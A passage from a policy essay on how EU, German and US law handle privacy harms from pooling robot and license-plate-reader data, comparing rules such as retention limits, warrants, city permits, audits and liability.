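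The EDPB also warns companies against relying on a lack of motive to identify people, because motives change and someone can be identified by accident. It does not count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore it. It expects AI agents to make identification quicker and cheaper, which is consistent with the few dollars per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid.

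The EDPB tests whether a dataset is anonymous by asking whether any record is unique to one person, whether someone could link it to other data about that person, and whether it supports a specific inference about them that general knowledge would not. The data is anonymous if all three answers are no, and needs more analysis if any answer is yes. For example, a company might remove the names from an app's location records but keep each user's movements over 24 hours. If a track shows a user in one residential building every night and in one office every working day, it reveals where they live and work.

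Two sets of robot logs that were each anonymous can become personal data when a company joins them, so anyone who links two datasets has to test again whether people can be identified from the combination. If they can, the company is responsible for complying with the GDPR.

A method of identification counts only if its results are accurate enough to act on. The EDPB's draft gives the example of software that infers the salaries of a whole workforce but gets only one right, with no way to tell which, and does not treat this as identification. Knowing someone's address makes matches far more reliable, so a company that held only a person's rough body measurements might fall outside the GDPR until it obtained that person's address.

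### EDPS v SRB

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice considered data that one organisation can link to a person but another perhaps cannot. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the key that linked codes to names. The SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU bodies, found that it should have. A lower court annulled that decision, but the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment on 4 September 2025.

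The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who has it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote a comment, that comment could be anonymous for Deloitte but personal data for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it could then identify the people who wrote them. The case applied a separate regulation for EU institutions, which is very closely modelled on the GDPR, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*.

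If a vacuum maker sent coded cleaning logs to a research company that could not identify the households, the logs would be anonymous for that company. It could analyse them without following the GDPR, at least until it obtained something that let it identify the households. The maker would still have to tell its customers about the recipient.

The ruling gives a company less freedom when it sends logs to someone who can identify people. If a company is reasonably likely to pass data to a third party, and nobody can rule out that the third party has realistic means of identifying people, the EDPB says the data is personal for the third party and indirectly for the company. A vacuum maker therefore could not call its logs anonymous if it removed the names but gave the logs to a delivery company that knows the addresses.

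This rule is sensible, but it relies on companies to judge what recipients of their data can do. Companies have an interest in concluding that the data is anonymous, and a bystander who does not know the data exists cannot dispute that conclusion.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have confirmed that information can be personal for one organisation but not for another, and that it does not become personal for a company merely because a potential later recipient could identify someone. The second provision would have weakened the rule on transfers just described, making it easier for robot companies to supply data to a pool without following the GDPR themselves.

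Supporters of the change think the GDPR covers too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the blog Truth on the Market, says regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". One can reasonably argue that a company should not have to handle data requests from people it cannot identify. But Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

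The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the existing definition. It wants to add rules on pseudonymisation, which covers measures such as replacing names with codes. An earlier Council note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed asking the EDPB for an opinion on when such measures prevent others from identifying someone. The opinion would not directly bind companies or national regulators.

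None of this is law yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February and then has to negotiate with the Council. The Council's position would also let companies train AI on personal data when this is in their legitimate interest, while giving people a right to object. That could help a company that wants to train robots on pooled video, but the right to object is of little use to a pedestrian who does not know which company filmed her. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, similarly writes in an article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that people who meet a robot may not know what company owns it or whether a person is steering it.

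### A home robot that films guests

The GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal or household activities. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice decided how far this exemption, as it appeared in the GDPR's predecessor, extends to cameras. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window, Ryneš gave the recording to the police, who identified two suspects. One of them complained about the camera.

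The court held that the exemption did not cover Ryneš because his camera also recorded public space. He therefore had to follow data protection rules, but the recording could still be lawful because the law lets people protect their property and families.

The GDPR's household exemption would probably cover the owner of a robot that films dinner guests inside her house, but probably not if she sent it to patrol the front path or a shared corridor in a block of flats. The GDPR still applies to a company that provides the means for household recording, so a guest whose image reaches the maker's servers has rights against the maker, even if the guest has none against the host.

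The GDPR also requires a robot maker to collect data for specific purposes and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on factors such as how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. A maker that stores video so the owner can check on her dog would have trouble justifying selling it to an insurer. Using the video to improve the robot's navigation is easier to defend, though a guest who appears in it might still not expect that use.

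A contractor that labels video on a robot maker's instructions cannot claim that the video is anonymous just because it does not know who the guests are. The EDPB judges the data from the maker's point of view in such cases, so the GDPR would cover the kind of labelling that led to the leaked Roomba picture.

### A delivery robot that films doorsteps

A delivery company cannot use the household exemption. It would probably argue that it has a legitimate interest in filming doorsteps to help its robots navigate and to prove that parcels arrived. That argument is plausible for a short clip of a parcel on a mat, but weaker if the company keeps months of clips showing who opened the door. Combining those clips with taxi records to profile the household would be very hard to reconcile with the original purpose.

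If two companies jointly decide why and how to pool their robots' records, the GDPR makes them joint controllers, and they share responsibility. They must agree on who handles which duties, and a person can exercise her rights against either company. A company cannot avoid this responsibility by never accessing the personal data. In a 2018 case about a business's Facebook page, the Court of Justice held the business jointly responsible with Facebook even though it received only anonymous statistics about visitors.

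Joint responsibility works less well when companies don't make decisions jointly. Suppose a data broker buys logs separately from a delivery company and a taxi company. Each seller is responsible for its own sale, and the broker is responsible for what it does with the logs. A person whose records both companies sold would have to find out about the broker before she could complain that it had combined them.

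The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before a company starts processing that is likely to create a high risk, which specifically includes large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. A single delivery robot might not meet that description, but a citywide fleet very likely would. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2017, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually requires an assessment. A fleet that monitors streets and pools the results would show two of them, systematic monitoring and "matching or combining datasets".

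A data protection impact assessment could identify the privacy risk of combining records before anyone combines them. However, a company normally assesses its own plans, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the result. Three companies could each assess an unremarkable log without considering what someone could learn from all three together.

### The German ruling on police analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than American courts in treating the combination of records as a problem separate from their collection. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), it reviewed laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search and connect data from different police databases. The court held that such analysis interferes with informational self-determination, a person's right to control information about herself. This applies to everyone whose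 data the software uses, even if police collected all the data lawfully.

An interference can still be lawful if a statute justifies it. The court considered how intrusive the original collection was and what the analysis could add, since software can produce new knowledge about a person from records that meant little separately. It found both states' provisions unconstitutional because they allowed overly broad analysis without strong enough grounds. They put almost no limit on the kinds of data or methods police could use, and police could include data about people who had only witnessed or reported a crime. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that analysis this intrusive requires an "identifiable danger" to something important.

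In the United States, *Chatrie* leaves open whether comparing records that police already hold is a search. In Germany, an officer who had lawfully obtained the vacuum, parcel and taxi logs would need a separate justification to run them through analysis software. German law is also clearer about whom police have searched when software scans everyone's records. In a 2018 decision on automatic plate readers, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a check interferes with the rights of every driver it includes, even those whose plates produce no match.

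Courts and legislatures must still decide how serious a particular analysis is and what danger would justify it. A legislature can settle some of this in advance, though, by banning certain data or methods. The ruling covers only police powers. An insurer that compared the same three logs would have to comply with the GDPR instead.

### The Illinois biometric statute

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The state law with the most force against robots is probably Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the basis of the lawsuits against Coco and Serve. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from the person. It also needs consent for most sharing,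 and it may not sell the data at all.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue a company without waiting for a regulator. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that plaintiffs need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023, the same court ruled that every scan was a new violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had scanned employees' fingerprints, estimated that this could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

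The consent rule comes close to banning face scanning by robots on a street, because a company could ask a customer for a release when she orders but cannot get one from everybody who walks past. The statute exempts contractors working for state or local government, so it might not apply to a security company's robots while they patrol for a city.

The bigger limitation is that the law protects particular body measurements, while much of what a pool can reveal comes from other records:

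| Record | GDPR | Illinois statute |
|---|---|---|
| Face scan of a customer collecting an order | Covered | Covered |
| Lidar signature of a pedestrian's walk | Covered if it can single her out | Not listed |
| Floor plan stored under an account | Covered | Not covered |
| Log of bedroom use stored under an account | Covered | Not covered |
| Hourly count of people at a busy corner | Usually not covered | Not covered |

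None of the three logs in the household example contains a face scan or a voiceprint, so a company could pool them without breaking the Illinois law. California's privacy law lists gait patterns as biometric information, but individuals can generally sue under it only after certain data breaches.

### How the EU Data Act could increase pooling

Some European law encourages companies to share robot data. The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people who own or rent a connected product a right to the data it generates. They can also tell the company holding the data to send it to another business, continuously and in real time where feasible. The purpose is to stop manufacturers from withholding data that an owner might want to give to an independent repairer or a competing service.

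The same right could make pooling much easier. For example, a company might offer to warn relatives when an elderly person seems unwell. With her permission, it could collect her vacuum's log, her humanoid's status reports and data from her other smart devices, even if the manufacturers would never have agreed to share this data with one another. The company could then infer illness from changes in her routine, but so could anyone who bought the pooled data or obtained it through a leak.

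Under the Act, the receiving company may use the data only for purposes agreed with the user, and may not profile people unless the service requires it. The largest online platforms cannot receive data this way. If the data is about someone other than the user, such as a flatmate, the company holding it needs a valid basis under the GDPR before sharing it. But the maker of a robot vacuum may not know that the owner has a flatmate, or whose bedroom a log describes.

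In the household example, the resident could obtain her vacuum's log but probably not the delivery robot's or the taxi's, because she does not own or rent those machines. The Act is therefore more likely to increase pooling inside homes than on streets. The Act also does not require a vacuum maker to upload the log, since the maker can design the robot to let its owner read the data directly from it.

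## Governance options compared

The EU Data Act encourages sharing because robot data can be useful to people other than the robot's maker. Limits on pooling reduce that benefit, and how much depends on what each use of the data requires.

Collision warnings require very little data. A car's warning about a child behind a lorry is useless a minute later, and it doesn't need to identify the child. Engineers who train robots want to keep recordings for longer, but they rarely need a name or an address. Criminal investigation is harder to reconcile with privacy because police want to know who was at a certain place at a certain time, often weeks afterwards, and data that lets them trace a suspect would also let them trace anyone else.

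### What plate readers do for crime

Nobody seems to have measured how many crimes pooled robot footage solves, so license plate readers are the best comparison. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams describe in City Journal how they compared 216 police agencies that had installed fixed cameras with similar-sized agencies that had not. Vehicle theft fell by about 11% in the first year relative to the agencies without cameras, and other property crime did not fall as much. Arrests for vehicle theft also rose, but the rise began before the cameras were installed, probably because departments bought them as part of a wider push against car thieves. Police did not recover noticeably more of the stolen cars, though they found the typical recovered car about six hours sooner.

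Earlier evidence is weaker. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny* reviews it and finds that most of the apparent benefits disappeared under more careful analysis. In Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, improvements in solving robberies and car thefts were no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers adjusted for differences between cases.

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find 10,000 missing people in a year (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). Police might have solved many of those cases anyway. The company has also claimed a role in solving 10% of reported US crime, but 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* reports that a researcher who oversaw the study behind that claim now questions how Flock conducted it.

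The 11% fall in car theft supports pooling, but the benefit may not carry over to robots, because pedestrians have no equivalent of a number plate that a camera can check against a list of stolen cars. Robot footage is more likely to help when a robot happens to record a crime, as in the Los Angeles hit-and-run.

### Eight kinds of rule

People who want to restrict license plate readers disagree about how far to go. *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026) calls the networks "inherently dangerous", while the Reason Foundation thinks a ban would be foolish. The table compares eight rules less drastic than a ban, as they might apply to robots.

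| Rule | Route to pooling it limits | Whom it binds | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent | Collection from people who can avoid the robot | Companies and places that host robots | Writing a vague notice |
| Short retention | Joining records long after robots made them | Whoever stores the records | Copying them before the deadline |
| Ban on joining records | Sales, mergers and combined searches | Companies, and police if the law includes them | Giving a false purpose |
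| Warrants | Police searches | Police | Buying the data or accepting it as a gift |
| Fleet impact assessment | Planned pooling, if a regulator can stop it | Companies and agencies that run fleets | Describing the plan narrowly |
| City permits | Uploading and sharing street recordings | Companies that need the city's permission | Persuading the state to overrule the city |
| Independent audits | Secret sharing and searching | Companies and police | Keeping poor logs |
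| Liability | Any route that leads to provable harm | Companies, and sometimes officials | Hiding the harm from the victim |

### Notice and consent

In a Brookings article, Postnikoff proposes signs that tell people what data nearby robots can collect, with a web link or code for more detail. For people who cannot use the sign, the robot would have a button that explains its sensors and lets them opt out of the data it has already recorded. She treats the button as a fallback because the robot may already have recorded a great deal about anyone close enough to press it.

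Good signs would have spared her the search for whoever ran the Incheon robots. They are also cheap. The main objection to relying on them is that companies could carry on much as before. A pedestrian could not learn from a sign on a delivery robot which other companies' records someone might later join to the robot's video. Opting out is also a problem because the company has to find a pedestrian in its recordings before it can delete that person's data, and it may need recognition software to do that.

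### Short retention

Nobody can join records that no longer exist, so deletion protects people even from companies and agencies that no rule anticipated. Limits for plate readers vary enormously:

| Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire police | 3 minutes |
| Proposal by New York civil liberties groups | 48 hours |
| Flock's default since 2026 | 7 days |
| Connecticut, Virginia and Washington | 21 days |
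| Arkansas, private landowners and businesses | 60 days |
| Alabama | 5 years |

The New Hampshire statute (New Hampshire General Court) lets police keep a plate record longer only in cases such as an alert that leads to an arrest. Police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they cannot look up where it was last week. The Arkansas limit, described in Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025), is the most relevant to robots because it binds private companies. The Alabama and Connecticut figures come from State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026).

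If the five pooled fleets in the earlier illustrative model deleted everything after 48 hours, they would hold about 3.1 sightings of a pedestrian at any time, and the chance of holding at least four would fall from 99% to about 37%. A 21-day limit would leave about 32 sightings, more than enough to identify her, but would still prevent the comparison used in the household example, between this month's routine and last spring's.

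Civil liberties groups in New York want a shorter limit of 48 hours (Campbell, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*, 2026). Opponents argue that victims sometimes report crimes late and investigations take time. Virginia's governor asked for 30 days instead of 21, and the House refused by one vote, according to Land Line. In Washington, critics say even 21 days is too long (Ban the Cams, *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*, 2026).

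A time limit fails if somebody copies the records before they are deleted. Flock's seven-day limit is also only a default that the company set and could change. A robot company would need separate limits for different records, since a delivery receipt has to be kept long enough to settle a complaint but the video of the doorstep usually doesn't.

### Bans on joining records

A ban on combining records across companies or purposes addresses mosaic harm most directly, but its reach depends heavily on its wording. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) covers data "captured by, derived, or inferred" from a plate reader. A robot law with the same wording would protect the inference that a resident is ill as well as the logs used to infer it. Connecticut's act covers software that reads "vehicle descriptors" as well as plates (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026),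 and a robot law could likewise cover clothing and gait.

Washington restricts license plate searches to listed purposes such as felonies, stolen vehicles and missing people. Connecticut forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement or to investigate reproductive care that is legal in the state. Police have reason to dislike such limits, since stolen cars cross city boundaries and investigators may not know in advance which records will matter. Companies that train robots would also object to a ban with no exceptions. Lawmakers could exempt collision warnings that expire within seconds, and perhaps training sets with exact times and places removed.

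Cities have found it hard to enforce limits on sharing. According to a review by the City of Berkeley (2026), Flock silently enabled a statewide search feature on 29 of the 30 cameras in Mountain View, California. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. In Pflugerville, Texas, officials had assured residents that nationwide sharing was off. A resident then obtained six months of logs showing 1,597,918 searches by outside agencies and 5,078 by the city's own police, according to Hoodline's *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (2026).

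Flock has since added filters meant to block searches that mention immigration or reproductive health (Hoodline 2026). An officer can get past such a filter by typing a different reason. If a ban covered only data sharing between companies, a company could avoid it by buying a competitor and combining the records internally.

### Warrants

The Institute for Justice has drafted a model law, the PEEPS Act, that would require police to get a warrant to see where a vehicle had been more than 24 hours earlier. It makes exceptions, including for stolen cars, emergencies and consent, and bans the sale of historical location data to private buyers. It would apply to government searches of almost any database of photographs or video, so it could probably cover much robot footage. The Reason Foundation supports the idea but calls the 24-hour cutoff "somewhat arbitrary".

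Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers internal rules such as query logging and supervisor approval. He doubts that collecting images of public conduct is a search, and asks how many cameras police could use before they needed a warrant. A statute can resolve that question by requiring a warrant regardless of the number of cameras.

The record of police misusing license plate readers is a strong reason to involve a judge. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the Institute for Justice's database of plate reader errors and abuse listed 170 incidents by late August 2026. The Institute's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes an Indiana deputy who faces more than 400 felony charges over an alleged 6,000 searches for his wife, his ex-girlfriend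 and others. Most of the dozens of stalking cases came to light because the victims complained, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few.

Warrants also matter when police have a legitimate reason to search. In Wisconsin, deputies used Flock to help find a man with an outstanding warrant. The same search showed his lawful trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and the deputies cited those trips to justify searching his car for drugs.

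A warrant rule delays investigations and sometimes leaves a case unsolved, as Phoenix police complain about Waymo. The rule also doesn't limit what data companies pool, and police can legally get around it. Resch reports in *Beyond Geofence Warrants* that federal agencies buy location data collected through advertising. A company can also volunteer its data, as Waymo did in San Mateo. A warrant law for robots would need to cover data purchases and limit voluntary disclosures to emergencies or crimes the company itself had noticed.

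### Impact assessments and city permits

European law already requires some companies to assess the privacy risks of their own plans. An assessment of the whole fleet would also cover what someone could learn by combining a company's records with those from other robots nearby. No company could do this alone, because none knows what data its competitors hold, so a city or regulator would have to collect descriptions of each company's data. Companies might reasonably resist showing competitors how their robots work. An assessment would have no effect on pooling unless someone could refuse the plan or attach conditions to it.

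A city can set privacy rules for delivery robots through permits. It could let the robots use its pavements only if the company deletes video within two days, keeps no video recorded near clinics or shelters, and reports every police request for data. Residents would then have some protection without having to negotiate with each company.

Plate reader contracts suggest cities have bargaining power. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone. Another campaign's total was less than half as large. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras (DeFlock The USA, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract*, 2026).

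Flock Safety has shortened its default retention period and now requires officers to enter a case code. In December it announced that it was cutting 28% of its staff and would soon launch a license plate reader with stronger safeguards (The Phoenix Focal's *Flock Safety Cuts 28% of Workforce as Cities Cancel Surveillance Contracts* (2026)).

*Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Mayors Innovation Project, 2026) reports that other cities value the cameras and that Dunwoody, Georgia, has kept using them. Tempe, Arizona, gave them up even though its monthly audits had found no misuse. Its mayor said the cameras had helped police, but he thought "the risk of misuse is too great". Nearby Cave Creek decided it could not guarantee residents' privacy once their data left the town.

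Cities can lose this power. *Procurement Power* (2025) describes vendors using cooperative purchasing agreements to avoid competitive bidding. States can also take a different view, as North Carolina did when it legalised plate readers on nearly every state road in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *North Carolina Legalizes AI Plate Cameras On Nearly Every State Road* (2026). In California, state agencies license robotaxis, so cities there have much less say over them than over delivery robots. City permits also don't cover robot vacuums in private homes.

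### Pavement data for cities

Some cities might ask delivery companies for more data. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring ways to use data and revenue from the robots to make pavements more accessible. This is a good idea because a delivery robot travels the pavements every day and has trouble with many of the same broken slabs and missing ramps as a wheelchair user. A city that inspects its pavements every few years could learn about a new obstacle within hours.

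But if several companies sent the city their raw video, the city would hold a combined pool that no single company had. Its police might be able to search that pool without asking any company, much as Sacramento's police used the public utility's electricity data. Residents and journalists might also be able to request the video under open-records laws. Kansas exempts plate reader data from such requests, but a state would have to write a similar exemption for robot data.

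A city could avoid most of these privacy harms by asking for reports of defects instead of recordings. A report might give the location of a cracked slab, the width still passable and the week in which a robot found it. It would leave out the image, the robot's route and the exact time, because a list of times and places could show which addresses received deliveries. The robot could produce the report on board and send nothing else. City staff would occasionally need a picture to check a report, and they could take one themselves.

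### Independent audits

Companies often offer access logs as a safeguard, but logs are useful only if people enter accurate and specific reasons for their searches. Mourtgos and Adams describe a Missouri city where 85% of license plate searches had a one-word explanation and fewer than 3% were tied to a criminal case. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of a plate-search system. He had allegedly run 20 searches of his own and logged each as "test" or "training".

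Outsiders have done better at catching misuse. In 2025, a sample audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that federal immigration authorities had obtained license plate data in violation of state law. In Florida, reporters noticed in a department's logs that one of its deputies had searched for one woman 300 times. Mourtgos and Adams want regular outside audits like the FBI's, which can lead to an agency losing access to the bureau's databases. They add that strict limits on access would leave fewer users to audit, which could make a longer retention period acceptable. Vendors already sell auditing tools, but they have an incentive not to embarrass their customers.

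To measure how much the pooled data reveals, which an audit of searches does not show, an auditor could recruit a few hundred residents, learn four places where each had been in the past week, and try to find them in the pool. The auditor would report the share found, the share wrongly matched, and how both changed as the search covered more of the city. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a robot fleet. A company could make itself look safe by having the auditor test only its own records, so the auditor should also be able to use any other data a likely buyer would have.

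### Liability

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid harms that lawmakers didn't think to ban. Liability can also help people whom the data falsely implicates. After a fatal crash in Florida, a Flock search led investigators to a woman's car. She spent 13 days in jail, although the car did not have a scratch on it (R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026)).

Victims of mosaic harm would struggle to sue under ordinary rules, because they would have to prove a loss and show which company caused it. Fixed damages, as in the Illinois biometric law, remove the need to prove a loss. Lawmakers could also make whoever combines the records liable for the resulting harm, and make any seller that knew what the buyer planned partly liable. Businesses will object that fixed damages can become ruinous, which is a fair concern given White Castle's estimate that it could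 owe $17 billion under the Illinois law. Capping the damages each person can collect would reduce that risk, but none of these rules would help victims who never find out they were harmed.

### A request for one afternoon outside a clinic

Suppose someone stabs a man outside a clinic at three in the afternoon. Police ask a delivery company, a robotaxi company and a security robot company for everything recorded nearby between noon and five. The recordings may show the attacker, but they will also show patients arriving, and the taxi accounts could supply some of their names. In a state that bans abortion, police might send the same request to find out who had an abortion.

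The closest precedent is the geofence warrant. Google received about 11,500 of these requests in 2020, according to Resch, and it objected to more than 3,000 over the years. Police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. One request in Albuquerque would have covered more than a thousand people at a funeral service, and the government withdrew it after Google went to court. Many requests were evidently broader than police needed. A small robot company might not have the lawyers to challenge them.

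| Rule | Police investigating the stabbing | Police looking for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent | Get everything | Get everything, except on patients who stayed away |
| Deletion after 48 hours | Get everything if they ask the next day | The same, but nothing if they ask a week later |
| Ban on joining, with listed purposes | Can compare the three sets | Cannot lawfully do so if the list excludes abortion |
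| Warrant | Get what a judge allows | May still get a warrant where abortion is a crime |
| Fleet impact assessment | Get everything, unless it led to conditions | The same |
| Permit barring stored video near clinics | Lose the delivery robot's video | Get no video from the delivery robot |
| Independent audit | Get everything | Get everything, but an auditor may notice later |
| Liability | Get everything with a court order | May meet a refusal if they have no order |

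The PEEPS Act does not require a warrant for recordings less than 24 hours old, although the Constitution still might. This leaves a gap when police request a robot's footage of a clinic visit that same evening. A single clinic visit is sensitive from the moment it happens, so a robot law should not make protection depend on the age of the footage.

A judge could narrow the stabbing request. The first order might cover only the pavement between ten to three and ten past three, with faces blurred. Police would then have to return and explain why they needed a particular person's face or taxi account. This resembles the three stages in *Chatrie*, except that a judge, rather than the police and the company, would approve each stage. The same judge should see all three requests, because each might seem modest on its own.

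The abortion request is harder to stop, since a warrant requires evidence of a crime and some states would treat the abortion as one. A rule like Connecticut's could help if the clinic and the data were both in a state that protected the patients. Not storing the video would protect the patients wherever the request came from, but it might also let the attacker go free.

Short retention could also be a problem under the narrow warrant. If the attacker had waited on the corner since noon, police might realise only days later that they needed the earlier footage, and by then it could have been deleted. A preservation order could prevent this by requiring the companies to keep the afternoon's recordings, without handing them over, until the judge had decided.
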